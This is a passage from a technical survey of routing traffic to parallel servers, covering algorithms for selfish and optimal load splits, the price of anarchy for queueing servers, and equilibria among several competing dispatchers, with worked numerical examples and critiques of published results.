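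The loads at the last trial level will not add up to exactly Λ, but dividing each by their sum gives probabilities that add up to one. This works best at the upper end of the final interval, where the total is slightly too large, because the correction then lowers every load. At the lower end, it would raise every load and might push a nearly full server past its capacity.

High traffic also lengthens the search, though only slightly. When 43.999 jobs arrive per second in the example, the spare capacity is 0.001 jobs per second out of a total of 44, and the equilibrium level is about 3,000 seconds. Finding that level to the microsecond takes 33 halvings instead of 17. Each further tenfold reduction in spare capacity adds three or four halvings.

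The precision we need depends on which routing we want. Suppose that at 10 jobs per second we mistakenly move 0.01 of them from server 1 to server 2. At the optimum, this raises the average latency by less than half a microsecond. The marginal latencies there are equal, so the first-order effects cancel and only a term proportional to the square of the error remains. At the equilibrium, the first-order effects do not cancel. The same mistake makes server 2 about 0.4 ms slower than server 1 and lowers the average latency by about 0.1 ms. An approximate optimum is therefore nearly as good as an exact one, but users in an approximate equilibrium can still gain by switching servers.

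Bisection gains one binary digit per step, whatever the function. Newton's method replaces the curve of total load against level with its tangent and moves to the level where the tangent reaches Λ. Patriksson warns that a pure Newton method may fail for this kind of problem, because the slope jumps wherever a server comes into use. Once we know which servers are in use, however, the curve for simple queues is smooth and flattens as the level rises. Newton's method then approaches the answer from below if it starts at the empty-server latency of the last server in use. In the example, it starts 37 ms too low, and the error falls to 9.6 ms, 0.64 ms and 3 microseconds in the first three steps. After the fourth, the error is below a tenth of a nanosecond. Bisection would need about 30 steps to reach the same accuracy.

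### Affine latencies

Rounding is unnecessary when latencies are affine, ℓ_i(x) = a_i + b_i x with b_i > 0. At level t, a server in use then carries load (t − a_i)/b_i, so the total load is a piecewise linear function of t. Patriksson points out that the last step of the search is therefore solving a linear equation, which has an exact solution, whereas for other functions the search generally does not end after finitely many steps.

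After sorting the servers by a_i, we need only two running sums over the servers so far, S = Σ 1/b_i and T = Σ a_i/b_i. The threshold of the next server is a_j S − T. Once the servers in use are known, the level is τ = (Λ + T)/S. Each server takes a fixed number of operations, so the O(n log n) sort takes the most time. If the inputs are fractions, the answers are also fractions.

With three servers of latencies 1 + x, 2 + x/2 and 4 + x, and 4 units of traffic, the equilibrium thresholds are 0, 1 and 7, so the equilibrium uses only the first two servers. These give S = 3 and T = 5, so τ = 3 and each carries a load of 2. The optimum comes from the same formulas with every slope doubled, since h_i(x) = a_i + 2b_i x. Doubling the slopes halves the thresholds to 0, 0.5 and 3.5, so the optimum uses all three servers. In general, when latencies are affine, the optimal routing gives each server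 half the load it would have at equilibrium with twice the traffic.

In this form, the algorithm has been part of traffic research since 1969, when Dafermos and Sparrow used it as part of a method for larger road networks. In other fields, the problem is called the continuous quadratic knapsack problem, because the function to minimise is quadratic. In 1984 Brucker showed how to solve it without sorting, in O(n) steps. His method finds the median of the a_i and computes the total load at that level. If the total is too small, every server in the lower half is in use and goes into the running sums. If the total is too large, every server in the upper half is idle. Either way, only half of the servers remain undecided, and the method repeats on those, so the work is proportional to n + n/2 + n/4 + …, which is less than 2n.

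In practice, sorting is usually faster than finding a median in guaranteed linear time, according to Schoot Uiterkamp, Gerards and Hurink (2020) in *On a reduction for a class of resource allocation problems*. They report that a third approach is generally faster still, although it can take O(n²) steps in the worst case. It first assumes that every server is in use, solves for the level, removes the servers whose load comes out negative, and repeats. In the example above, the first round gives a level of 3.25 and a load of −0.75 on the third server. The second round, without that server, gives the correct level of 3. The worst case, which Schoot Uiterkamp and colleagues call pathological, arises when each round removes only one server. Research on the problem continues, for example in *Dynamic-Threshold Algorithms for the Continuous Quadratic Knapsack Problem* (2026).

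The main result of Schoot Uiterkamp and colleagues extends the linear-time bound to some latencies that are not affine. They consider costs of the form a_i f(x_i/a_i + b_i), where the numbers a_i and b_i may differ between servers but the convex function f is the same for all. They prove that the solution for f(y) = y²/2 is optimal for every other such f. Simple queues at equal distances fit this form, although the paper does not mention them. At equilibrium, such queues have equal latency exactly when they have equal spare capacity, μ_i − x_i, which is a linear condition. At the optimum, they have equal values of (μ_i − x_i)/√μ_i, which is also a linear condition. Unequal travel delays make the problem harder to compute in the sense that this method no longer applies, because d_i shifts the value of the latency function and not its argument, so no single f fits all the servers.

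### The best possible running time

For general convex functions, the best running times come from the literature on resource allocation. Patriksson surveyed this literature, and so much work followed that Patriksson and Strömberg (2015) updated the survey in *Algorithms for the continuous nonlinear resource allocation problem*. Later work includes *New Lagrangian dual algorithms for solving the continuous nonlinear resource allocation problem* (2024).

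The fastest known methods for general functions avoid inversions. A greedy method divides the traffic into B small packets and places them one at a time, each on the server where it adds least to the total delay. Since marginal latency rises with load, this produces the best possible division of the packets. But it takes B rounds, which is exponential in the length of the input in bits, as *A Survey of Algorithms for Separable Convex Optimization with Linear Ascending Constraints* (2016) points out.

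*Lower and Upper Bounds for the Allocation Problem* (Hochbaum, 1994) combines the greedy method with scaling. The algorithm starts with large packets and puts each on the server where the next small packet would add least. It then removes the last large packet from every server, halves the packet size and continues. Removing one packet per server is enough to undo any overshoot, so each round places only about 2n packets. There are about log(B/n) rounds.

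According to Vidal and colleagues, the best such algorithms take O(n log(B/n)) steps for packets. For divisible traffic, where B is the total traffic, they find loads within ε of the optimal ones in O(n log(B/ε)) steps. Schoot Uiterkamp and colleagues give a slightly larger bound for divisible traffic, O(n log(nB/ε)). Both groups count each evaluation of a cost function as one step. By the same count, the nested bisection above needs about log r times as many steps. The scaling method finds the equilibrium instead of the optimum if it uses latency in place of marginal latency.

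An algorithm that may only compare costs cannot do much better. There are at least (B/n)^(n−1) ways to divide B packets among n servers, and each is the optimum for some set of convex functions. A yes-or-no comparison can at best halve the number of candidates, so some inputs require at least (n − 1) log₂(B/n) comparisons. For 1,000 servers and a million packets, this is about 10,000 comparisons. A strongly polynomial algorithm is one whose number of steps depends only on n, not on B. Hochbaum also proved that no such algorithm exists for general convex functions, even if it may do arithmetic with the values as well as compare them.

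Vidal and colleagues state that O(n log(B/ε)) is the best possible even with arithmetic, but Hochbaum's abstract derives the matching lower bound from comparisons only. The difference matters for queues because Newton's method does arithmetic with the latency formula, and in the example it gained far more than one binary digit per step. The lower bounds do not apply to affine latencies, because a few numbers describe each function completely.

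All these methods are fast enough for realistic numbers of servers. Vidal and colleagues solved instances of a harder problem, which also limits partial sums, with up to a million variables in a few seconds. The choice of method still matters when the inverses have no formula. Patriksson describes 1998 experiments by Kodialam and Luss with 10,000 variables. When the level had a formula, the fastest method was the one that removes variables with impossible values, followed by going through the thresholds in order. Without a formula, bisection was much faster than either, and going through the thresholds in order slowed down badly because it needed new numerical inversions at every step.

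## Queueing servers: formulas and the cost of selfish routing at each load

If every server is a simple queue, known as M/M/1, and all are equally far away, the selfish routing, the optimal routing and the price of anarchy have exact formulas, so computing the routings requires no search. The formulas also show how the inefficiency of selfish routing rises and falls with traffic. In "M/M/1", the Ms stand for "memoryless" arrivals and service times, and the 1 stands for a single processor.

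### Equal distances

Let every server have the same travel delay d, and number the servers from fastest to slowest. At equilibrium, all servers in use then have equal spare capacity, μ_i − x_i. If k servers are in use and M_k is their total capacity, they share the total spare capacity M_k − Λ equally:

μ_i − x_i = (M_k − Λ)/k and τ = d + k/(M_k − Λ).

At the optimum, equal marginal latencies make spare capacity proportional to √μ_i instead. If m servers are in use and R_m is the sum of the square roots of their capacities,

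μ_i − x_i = √μ_i (M_m − Λ)/R_m.

A server four times as fast as another thus keeps twice as much spare capacity, and its jobs spend half as long there. To get the average latency, write the total delay at server i, without travel, as x_i/(μ_i − x_i) = μ_i/(μ_i − x_i) − 1. Adding these up and dividing by Λ gives

U = d + (1/Λ) (R_m²/(M_m − Λ) − m).

Server j comes into use when the total arrival rate exceeds Σ_{i<j} (μ_i − μ_j) at equilibrium and Σ_{i<j} (μ_i − √(μ_i μ_j)) at the optimum.

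Once all servers are in use in both routings, selfish users overload exactly those servers whose √μ_i is above average. Altman, Ayesta and Prabhu (2009), in *Load Balancing in Processor Sharing Systems*, also describe the equilibrium as the routing that maximises the product of the spare capacities. This follows from the potential function, which for these queues is a constant minus the sum of the logarithms of the spare capacities. Because the spare capacities have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal.

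Bell and Stidham described the structure of both selfish and optimal routing in 1983. In 2007, Haviv and Roughgarden derived the ratio between the two average latencies for the exponential case in *The price of anarchy in an exponential multi-server*.

The formulas also hold for service times that aren't exponential if each server works on all its jobs at once and divides its speed equally among them, as many web servers roughly do. Under this rule, called processor sharing, average latency depends on the average job size but not on how much sizes vary. Altman and colleagues prove that a dispatcher gains nothing from knowing each job's size under processor sharing. Knowing sizes can help when servers take jobs in order of arrival. If those servers are equally fast, the best policy sends each one a separate range of sizes, so that short jobs don't get stuck behind long ones.

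### A fast server and a slow one

Take two servers with capacities 4 and 1 and no travel delay. The optimum starts using the slow server at Λ = 4 − √4 = 2, and selfish users start at Λ = 4 − 1 = 3. Up to Λ = 2 both routings send everything to the fast server, so the price of anarchy is 1. Between 2 and 3, the equilibrium latency is 1/(4 − Λ) and the optimal average is (2Λ − 1)/(Λ(5 − Λ)). Above 3 the equilibrium latency is 2/(5 − Λ), and the ratio simplifies to

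2Λ/(2Λ − 1).

| Offered traffic | Equilibrium latency | Optimal average latency | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.667 | 0.640 | 1.042 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.833 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.000 | 1.750 | 1.143 |
| close to 5 | unbounded | unbounded | 10/9 ≈ 1.111 |

The ratio peaks at 1.2, at the load where selfish users are about to start using the slow server. At that load, optimal routing sends only a ninth of the jobs to the slow server. Those jobs take 1.5 time units instead of 1, but the other eight ninths take 0.75.

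The peak is a sharp corner because the slope of the equilibrium latency changes there. Just below Λ = 3, the fast server takes all additional traffic, and latency rises by 1 per unit of traffic. Just above it, the two servers share the additional traffic, and the slope is 0.5. The optimal average latency U has no corner there. It rises at the rate (γ − U)/Λ, where γ is the increase in total delay per unit of traffic at the optimum, and γ does not jump when a server comes into use. At Λ = 3 this rate is 0.472, or 57 percent of the average latency of 0.833. The equilibrium latency grows by 100 percent of its value per unit of traffic just before the corner and by 50 percent just after it, so the ratio rises before the corner and falls after it.

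### Light traffic and full load

When traffic is light enough, both routings use only the server with the lowest empty-server latency, and the price of anarchy is exactly 1. (If several servers tie for first place, the ratio only tends to 1 as traffic vanishes.) Near full load, queueing delays grow so large that travel delays no longer matter, even if they differ between servers. Mancuso and colleagues show that the ratio for n simple queues then tends to

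n Σ_i μ_i / (Σ_i √μ_i)².

This is 1 if all capacities are equal, and greater than 1 otherwise. For the servers with capacities 15, 9 and 20 in the earlier example, it is 1.026.

Roads differ from queues in heavy traffic if their latencies are polynomials, as traffic engineers usually assume. Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017), in *When Is Selfish Routing Bad?*, prove that the price of anarchy then tends to 1 in both light and heavy traffic, on any network. In their calculation for the road network of Sioux Falls, a standard test case, the ratio is 1 up to about 37,000 trips per hour, then rises, and falls back to about 1.005 at the median traffic of 360,000. Polynomial latencies set no capacity limit, so traffic can grow until differences between roads no longer affect the ratio. Traffic in a queue can never exceed capacity, and differences in capacity still affect the ratio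 as traffic approaches that limit.

Selfish routing can remain inefficient in very light and very heavy traffic even when latencies are convex. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues construct three parallel links with smooth, convex latencies where the ratio exceeds 1 by at least a fixed amount at every level of traffic. The growth rate of these latencies keeps oscillating however small or large the load becomes.

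### The worst case for n servers

For simple queues at equal distances, Haviv and Roughgarden proved that the price of anarchy never exceeds the number of servers. Suppose first that there is no travel delay. At equilibrium every server in use has the same latency τ, so its spare capacity is 1/τ. Each idle server has an empty-server latency 1/μ_i of at least τ, so its spare capacity μ_i is at most 1/τ. The total spare capacity of the n servers is therefore at most n/τ. Any other routing of the same traffic leaves the same total, so no single server can have spare capacity above n/τ or latency below τ/n. The optimal average latency is thus at least τ/n, compared with τ at equilibrium. Adding the same travel delay to every server brings the ratio closer to 1, so the bound still holds.

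Haviv and Roughgarden also showed that no smaller bound holds for all cases. Their result can be illustrated with one fast server of capacity Λ + 1 and n − 1 slow servers of capacity 1. Selfish users all choose the fast server, where latency is 1, because an empty slow server also has latency 1. The optimum moves a small part of the traffic to the slow servers, which multiplies the spare capacity of the fast one. With two servers, the ratio is 1.69 at Λ = 99 and 1.96 at Λ = 9,999, so capacities must differ by a very large factor before the ratio gets near the bound.

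Altman and colleagues found that the bound no longer holds if time costs more at some servers than at others. In their model, a job at server i incurs a cost of c_i per unit of time. Spare capacity is then proportional to c_i at equilibrium and to √(c_i μ_i) at the optimum, and the ratio of total cost at equilibrium to total cost at the optimum can be arbitrarily large even with two servers.

### What unequal distances break

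When travel delays differ, server i has a spare capacity of 1/(τ − d_i) at equilibrium. Spare capacities are then no longer equal, so the algorithm must again search for τ. Mancuso and colleagues point out that the earlier derivations of the price of anarchy fail for this reason.

The bound of n fails too. Suppose a nearby server has no travel delay and can complete 1,000 jobs per second, and a huge data centre is 100 ms away, with a capacity of 100,000. At 990 jobs per second, selfish users all choose the nearby server, where latency is 100 ms, because a job sent to the data centre would take 100.01 ms. Moving 90 jobs per second to the data centre would multiply the nearby server's spare capacity by ten and reduce its latency to 10 ms. The average would fall to 18.2 ms, so the price of anarchy is 5.5 with only two servers. In general, if selfish users fill a fraction u of the nearby server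 just before they start using the data centre, and the data centre has ample capacity, the ratio is

(1 + 1/√(1 − u))/2,

which grows without bound as u approaches 1.

Mancuso and colleagues conclude from their examples that selfish routing is only slightly worse than optimal routing unless the system is deep in saturation and service times vary to an unrealistic degree. This is wrong as a general rule. The case above is a counterexample, with exponential service times and traffic at about one percent of total capacity. The gap depends on whether the nearest server is close to saturation while a large one further away is idle.

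### Variable service times

Real jobs are rarely exponential. The M/G/1 queue has the same random arrivals and serves jobs in order of arrival, but it allows any distribution of service times (the G stands for "general"). Its average latency depends on one more number, the coefficient of variation C_i, which is the standard deviation of the service time divided by its mean. It is 0 if all jobs take equally long and 1 for exponential service. With κ_i = (1 + C_i²)/2, Mancuso and colleagues give

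ℓ_i(x) = d_i + (1/μ_i) (1 + κ_i x/(μ_i − x)),

h_i(x) = d_i + (1/μ_i) (1 + κ_i x(2μ_i − x)/(μ_i − x)²).

Both functions still have simple inverses. If w = μ_i(t − d_i) − 1, which is positive whenever t exceeds the empty-server latency, then

ℓ_i^{-1}(t) = μ_i w/(κ_i + w) and h_i^{-1}(t) = μ_i (1 − 1/√(1 + w/κ_i)).

The threshold algorithm therefore runs as quickly as it does for M/M/1 queues. But the closed formulas for the level are gone, even at equal distances. The reason becomes clear if one rewrites the latency as

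ℓ_i(x) = d_i + (1 − κ_i)/μ_i + κ_i/(μ_i − x).

Apart from the factor κ_i, this is the latency of a simple queue whose travel delay has changed by (1 − κ_i)/μ_i. The change differs between servers of different speeds, so variable service times affect the formulas in the same way as unequal distances.

Near full load, the price of anarchy tends to

Σ_i κ_i Σ_i μ_i / (Σ_i √(κ_i μ_i))².

If all servers have the same coefficient of variation, the κ's cancel and the limit is the same as for simple queues. If the service times of one server j become increasingly variable while the others stay fixed, the limit approaches Σ_i μ_i/μ_j. For the cloud server in the three-server example, this is 44/20 = 2.2. Mancuso and colleagues plot the worst ratio for this case in their preprint. Once the variability is high enough, the worst load switches from an activation threshold to full load.

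Increasing the variability of all three servers together lowered the peak of the price of anarchy. Over most of the range, the extra delay from selfish routing hardly changed in milliseconds, but it became a smaller share of the total delay because the total grew. An operator who looks only at the price of anarchy could mistake this for an improvement.

### Finding the worst load

To decide whether central control is worthwhile, an operator may want to know the highest price of anarchy at any load. The preprint states as a theorem that the price of anarchy is a piecewise convex function of Λ, convex between neighbouring equilibrium thresholds and between the last threshold and full load. A convex curve is highest at one end of its interval, so if the theorem were true, the operator would only have to compute both routings at each threshold and take the limit at full load. For 1,000 servers,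 this is about 1,000 computations.

In the published paper, Mancuso and colleagues call the same statement a conjecture, although their introduction still describes the result about the maximum as proven. They argue that after each activation, selfish latency soon grows faster than the optimal average. This would show only that the ratio rises, whereas convexity requires its slope to increase.

A small example refutes the conjecture for general latencies. Let

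ℓ_1(x) = 1/(1 − x) and ℓ_2(x) = 1/(1 − x) + 10x.

Both functions are increasing and convex, as the conjecture requires. The second server is like a queue behind a road that gets slower with traffic. Each server has capacity 1 and a latency of 1 when empty, so selfish and optimal routing both use both servers from the first job. There is therefore only one interval, from zero to full load at Λ = 2.

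The ratio tends to 1 at both ends of the load range. With almost no traffic, every job takes one time unit however the traffic is split. Near full load, the queueing delays at the two equal-capacity servers grow without bound, while the term 10x stays below 10. The ratio is higher in between. At Λ = 1, selfish users put a load of 0.744 on server 1 and 0.256 on server 2, and everyone's latency is 3.905. The optimal loads are 0.666 and 0.334, with an average latency of 3.611, so the ratio is about 1.08. At Λ = 1.5 it is about 1.17. Because the ratio rises from 1 and then returns to 1, it is not a convex function of the load. An operator who checked only the activation thresholds and full load would find a worst ratio of 1 and wrongly conclude that selfish routing is always optimal.

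*The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* gave a milder counterexample five years before the preprint, using two parallel links with latencies x and 1 + x². Selfish users start using the second link at a traffic threshold of 1, where the ratio is 1.23. At a traffic of 3, selfish and optimal routing both put loads of 2 and 1 on the links, so the ratio is 1. It tends to 1 again in heavy traffic, with a peak of only about 1.013 in between, away from the threshold. The curve is therefore not piecewise convex, but checking the ratio at the threshold would still have given the maximum.

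### What remains for simple queues

For M/M/1 queues without travel delays, the conjecture is true, and the formulas above prove it. Suppose k servers are in use at equilibrium and m at the optimum, and let c = m M_m − R_m², which is never negative. The ratio is

k Λ (M_m − Λ) / ((M_k − Λ)(mΛ − c)).

Partial fractions turn this into a constant plus non-negative multiples of 1/(M_k − Λ) and 1/(mΛ − c), all of which are convex in Λ. When the optimum starts using another server, m changes, but the ratio's slope doesn't jump, because the optimal average has no corner. The ratio is therefore convex between neighbouring equilibrium thresholds.

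The conjecture fails even for M/M/1 queues when the servers are at unequal distances. In a counterexample, one server has no travel delay and a capacity of 2,500 jobs per second, and nine servers with a capacity of 100 each are in a data centre 100 ms away. Selfish users start using the data centre when the load reaches 2,491 jobs per second. The curve should be convex from there to full load at 3,400.

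| Offered traffic (jobs per second) | Equilibrium latency (ms) | Optimal average latency (ms) | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,491 | 110.0 | 12.6 | 8.72 |
| 2,800 | 115.2 | 24.8 | 4.65 |
| 3,200 | 146.6 | 51.5 | 2.84 |
| 3,300 | 194.9 | 81.7 | 2.39 |
| close to 3,400 | unbounded | unbounded | 1.73 |

If the curve were convex, its value at 3,300 would be at most 2.29, the average of 2.84 at 3,200 and 1.73 at 3,400. The actual value is 2.39. The curve is not convex because travel delays dominate the ratio until very close to full load, and then it drops quickly to the limit set by the capacities. Even so, the worst load is the activation threshold, as Mancuso and colleagues predict. The operator only needs to know whether the maximum for M/M/1 queues always lies at either a threshold or full load, and this example leaves that open.

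*The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* proves this weaker statement for affine latencies. Between neighbouring thresholds, the ratio rises, falls, or falls and then rises, so it never peaks strictly between them. The proof uses the fact that optimal loads are half the equilibrium loads at twice the traffic, which makes the ratio a quotient of two similar quadratics. Latencies with a capacity limit do not have this property.

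More recent work has studied how smooth the curve is. Wu and Möhring proved in *Phase Transitions of the Price-of-Anarchy Function in Multi-Commodity Routing Games* (2023) that the ratio changes continuously with both the traffic and the latency functions. In *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2026), Wang, Shao and Wu prove that in networks with many origin-destination pairs, each with its own traffic level, the ratio is differentiable except on a set of traffic levels of measure zero. On parallel servers with a single stream of traffic, the ratio can fail to be differentiable only at the equilibrium thresholds. Wang and colleagues also show that, for affine latencies, the maximum over each region with a fixed set of routes in use lies on the region's boundary. None of these results locates the worst load for queues.

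An operator can still bound the worst ratio without the conjecture. The equilibrium latency τ and the optimal average latency U both rise with traffic, so for any load between a and b, the ratio is at most τ(b)/U(a). If τ(b) is one percent higher than τ(a), this bound is one percent above the ratio at a. The operator can start at the lowest empty-server latency, raise τ by one percent at a time, add up the loads ℓ_i^{-1}(τ) to find the traffic at each level, and compute the optimum for that traffic. The highest ratio found is within one percent of the true maximum over the range covered. About 700 levels cover latencies up to a thousand times the starting value. The number of levels is inversely proportional to the tolerance, so the method is slow at high precision, but few operators need more than two digits of the price of anarchy.

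### Calculated peaks and a test on real servers

In the three-server example with the distant cloud, Mancuso and colleagues report that the ratio peaks just below 1.15. It is 1.035 when selfish users start using the second server, dips slightly, and then climbs to 1.146 when they start using the cloud, at 11.87 jobs per second, or only 27 percent of total capacity. Without travel delays, the same three servers would have a peak of 1.069, so distance roughly doubles the worst relative loss. In their other example, with three servers near the users, the ratio peaks at 1.21, again when users start using the last server, at 256 jobs per second, or 43 percent of capacity.

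Mancuso and colleagues also compared their model with measurements. They set up three servers in different parts of Europe, each with a single working thread and a fixed service time. Clients at one location sent the servers 100-byte requests. Two clients generated the measured traffic, about 5 percent of total capacity, while another provided background load. The researchers measured travel delays with ping packets, used the averages to compute the selfish and optimal routings, and programmed a routing node to split the traffic accordingly. The measured average latencies, plotted with 90 percent confidence intervals, agreed well with the model's predictions. The difference between selfish and optimal routing was generally small.

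The paper lists the travel delays as 20, 34 and 43.5 ms and the capacities as 4.66, 5.00 and 10.20 jobs per second, "in order of activation". These numbers imply empty-server latencies of 234.6, 234.0 and 141.5 ms, so the third server should come first by the paper's own rule. Either the order or some of the numbers must be wrong, so the predicted curves are difficult to reproduce from the paper.

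The agreement supports the latency model, particularly its use of a single average travel delay in place of a fluctuating one. It is not evidence that selfish users would reach the equilibrium, because the researchers computed the equilibrium beforehand and imposed it through the routing node. The preprint justifies this by saying that rational players can work out the equilibrium "without actually playing", but to do so they would need to know every server's capacity and distance, and the total traffic. Real users would more likely try servers and switch when they find a faster one, and the experiment did not test whether such switching settles down.

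## Several dispatchers sharing the same servers

So far the traffic has belonged either to a single operator or to countless tiny users, but many systems lie in between. If several online services share a group of servers, each may run its own dispatcher, which controls a sizeable share of the traffic and tries to minimize only the latency of its own jobs. *Performance of Non-Cooperative Routing over Parallel Non-Observable Queues* (Brun, 2016) surveys this game, which Orda, Rom and Shimkin introduced in 1993. Each dispatcher is a splittable player, because it may divide its traffic among servers.

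Suppose there are K players. Player k controls traffic Λ_k and sends x_{k,i} of it to server i, whose total load is x_i. The player minimises the total delay of its own jobs, Σ_i x_{k,i} ℓ_i(x_i).

### One player's best response

Hold the loads of all the other players fixed, and let y_i be their load on server i. If player k adds a load z, the latency there is ℓ_i(y_i + z), which is still increasing and convex in z. The player therefore faces the problem of the social optimum with shifted latency functions, and the threshold algorithm solves it. The servers are now ranked by ℓ_i(y_i), the latency before the player sends anything. At the best response there is a level γ_k such that

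ℓ_i(x_i) + x_{k,i} ℓ_i'(x_i) = γ_k on every server the player uses, and ℓ_i(x_i) ≥ γ_k on every other server.

The second term on the left covers only the delay that a little more traffic inflicts on the player's own jobs.

For a simple queue, the other players' load y_i on server i reduces its capacity from μ_i to μ_i − y_i. Take the earlier pair of servers with capacities 4 and 1, no travel delay and a total traffic of 3.5. Player A controls 3 units of traffic and player B controls 0.5. If B sends everything to the fast server, A has capacities of 3.5 and 1, and its best response leaves spare capacities in the ratio √3.5 to 1. A therefore sends 2.52 units to the fast server and 0.48 to the slow one. This is an equilibrium because B has no reason to change either. A little more of B's traffic would add to its total delay at a rate of 1.55 on the fast server and 1.91 on the slow one. B's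 jobs take 1.02 time units on average and A's take 1.16. The smaller player does better because A sends some of its jobs to the slow server to reduce the delay for the rest, which also speeds up B's jobs, while B sends none of its own there.

One way to look for an equilibrium is a local search in which the players respond to each other in turn. When they wrote *Equilibrium Computation in Atomic Splittable Routing Games with Convex Cost Functions*, Bhaskar and Lolakapuri (2018) knew of no search of this kind that always converges.

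### Identical players

If all players control the same amount of traffic, no such search is necessary. Each sends x_i/K to server i, so the condition for a best response becomes

ℓ_i(x_i) + x_i ℓ_i'(x_i)/K = γ on every server in use,

with the same γ for every player. The left side increases with load and equals ℓ_i(0) on an empty server. The ranking of the servers is therefore the usual one, and the threshold algorithm works with this function in place of h_i. With K = 1 the function is the marginal latency, which gives the optimum. As K grows, the second term vanishes and the routing approaches the Wardrop equilibrium.

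Brun expresses the equilibrium among K equal players as the solution to a convex minimisation problem. Divided by K, the objective is a weighted average of the total delay, which the optimum minimises, and the potential Φ for tiny users, which the Wardrop equilibrium minimises. The weights are 1/K and 1 − 1/K, respectively.

For simple queues, the inverse needs only one square root. With w = t − d_i and c = 1 − 1/K, server i reaches level t at the load

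μ_i − (c + √(c² + 4wμ_i/K))/(2w).

For the servers with capacities 4 and 1, this gives the following results:

| Number of equal players | Traffic at which the slow server comes into use | Load on the slow server at Λ = 3.5 | Average latency at Λ = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (optimum) | 2 | 0.500 | 1.143 |
| 2 | 2.314 | 0.464 | 1.147 |
| 5 | 2.620 | 0.398 | 1.176 |
| 10 | 2.774 | 0.348 | 1.214 |
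| 100 | 2.971 | 0.264 | 1.312 |
| Tiny users | 3 | 0.250 | 1.333 |

Two players do only 0.4 percent worse than the optimum, while tiny users do 17 percent worse. Each of the two players takes account of half the delay that its traffic causes, which here is nearly enough to reach the optimum.

### How much latency several dispatchers cost

For a given total traffic, the equilibrium has the highest total cost when every dispatcher controls the same share, at least if servers differ only in speed and in the cost of time spent there. Brun reports this theorem, proved with Prabhu. In the example, the average latency is 1.147 with the equal split and 1.145 with the split into 3 and 0.5. An operator who doesn't know how the traffic is divided can therefore compute the equilibrium for K equal dispatchers and use its total cost as an upper bound.

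The theorem also implies that adding dispatchers never improves the worst case. Doncel, Ayesta and colleagues point out in *On the Efficiency of Non-Cooperative Load Balancing* that K dispatchers are the same as K + 1 dispatchers with no traffic at one of them, and splitting the traffic equally among K + 1 is at least as bad.

If time is weighted more heavily at some servers than at others, the price of anarchy over all systems with K dispatchers lies between K/(2√K − 1) and √K, whatever the number of servers. These bounds are 1.09 and 1.41 for two dispatchers, and 5.3 and 10 for 100. With tiny users, the price of anarchy in this case is unbounded. If time is weighted equally everywhere and servers have only two speeds, Doncel and colleagues show that the price of anarchy is at most K/(2√K − 1). It approaches this value only when the slow servers are vastly slower and vastly more numerous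 than the fast ones. They consider such extremes unlikely in a real data centre and conclude that the price of anarchy is too pessimistic a measure.

They also refute what they call a common belief, that selfish dispatchers do most harm near saturation. For any fixed number of dispatchers and simple queues at equal distances, the ratio of equilibrium to optimal latency tends to 1 as traffic approaches total capacity. The formula for identical players explains why. If s is a server's spare capacity, the quantity that players equalise is

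(1 − 1/K)/s + μ/(Ks²).

As s shrinks, the second term dominates, and equalising that term alone makes spare capacity proportional to √μ, as it is at the optimum. Tiny users equalise only 1/s, so their average latency stays above the optimum even as s shrinks. In the example, when traffic is 4.9 out of a capacity of 5, average latency is 11 percent above the optimum with tiny users but within 0.01 percent of it with two equal players.

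When the servers have two speeds, Doncel and colleagues prove that the ratio peaks at the traffic level where the dispatchers are about to start using the slow servers. In the two-player example, the peak is only 1.016, at a traffic of 2.314, or 46 percent of capacity. One of their larger cases has 100 servers of capacity 100 and 300 of capacity 10. Their formulas give a peak ratio of 1.03 at 58 percent of capacity for two dispatchers, and 1.14 at 63 percent for five. A similar rule for three or more speeds is only a conjecture.

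These results don't cover unequal travel delays, which caused the largest losses among tiny users. In the earlier example of a nearby server with a capacity of 1,000 and a huge data centre 100 ms away, tiny users had 5.5 times the optimal latency at 990 jobs per second. With the same traffic, two equal dispatchers have 1.05 times the optimal latency, and ten have 1.62 times. As the nearby server's capacity grows, with the rest of the example unchanged, the peak ratio of equilibrium to optimal latency for K dispatchers approaches K/(2√K − 1). Two servers at different distances can therefore reach a ratio that otherwise requires a very large and lopsided server farm.

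### Unequal players

When players control different amounts of traffic, each has its own level γ_k, which depends on what the other players do. The equilibrium on parallel servers is still unique under convexity assumptions, as Orda, Rom and Shimkin proved in 1993. *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (Harks, 2026) gives a more general proof, which is short for parallel servers.

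Suppose there are two equilibria, x and y, with different total loads, and consider the group of servers that carry less load in x. Some player sends less traffic to this group in x than in y. It therefore sends less to some server i in the group and more to some server j outside it. Write m_i for the player's own marginal latency on server i, which is the left side of its best-response condition. On server i, both the total load and the player's load are lower in x, so m_i is lower in x. By the same reasoning, m_j is higher in x. But the player uses j in x and i in y, and it only uses servers where its marginal latency is lowest. Hence

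m_j(x) ≤ m_i(x) < m_i(y) ≤ m_j(y) < m_j(x),

which is impossible. If the total loads are equal, the same comparison works for any player whose own loads differ.

Uniqueness doesn't by itself provide a way to compute the equilibrium. For affine latencies ℓ_i(x) = a_i + b_i x that are the same for all players, a potential function does. Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses showed that the equilibrium minimises a convex function, which on parallel servers is

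Σ_i [a_i x_i + (b_i/2)(x_i² + Σ_k x_{k,i}²)].

The potential function's derivative with respect to x_{k,i} is a_i + b_i x_i + b_i x_{k,i}, which is player k's marginal latency on server i. Standard convex optimisation methods can therefore approximate the equilibrium in polynomial time.

This approach fails for curved latencies. If a function has the players' marginal latencies as its derivatives, the effect of player l's load on player k's marginal latency must equal the effect of k's load on l's. The first effect is ℓ_i' + x_{k,i} ℓ_i'' and the second is ℓ_i' + x_{l,i} ℓ_i''. They are equal only if ℓ_i'' = 0 or the two players have the same load on server i. According to Bhaskar and Lolakapuri, until 2018 efficient algorithms were known only for affine latencies or for identical players.

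### Searching for the players' levels

Bhaskar and Lolakapuri gave the first algorithms for general convex latencies on parallel servers with unequal players. Their idea is to guess the levels γ_k and compute the traffic that would produce them. Given the levels, one can treat each server separately. If a set S of players uses server i, adding up their best-response conditions gives

|S| ℓ_i(x_i) + x_i ℓ_i'(x_i) = Σ_{k∈S} γ_k.

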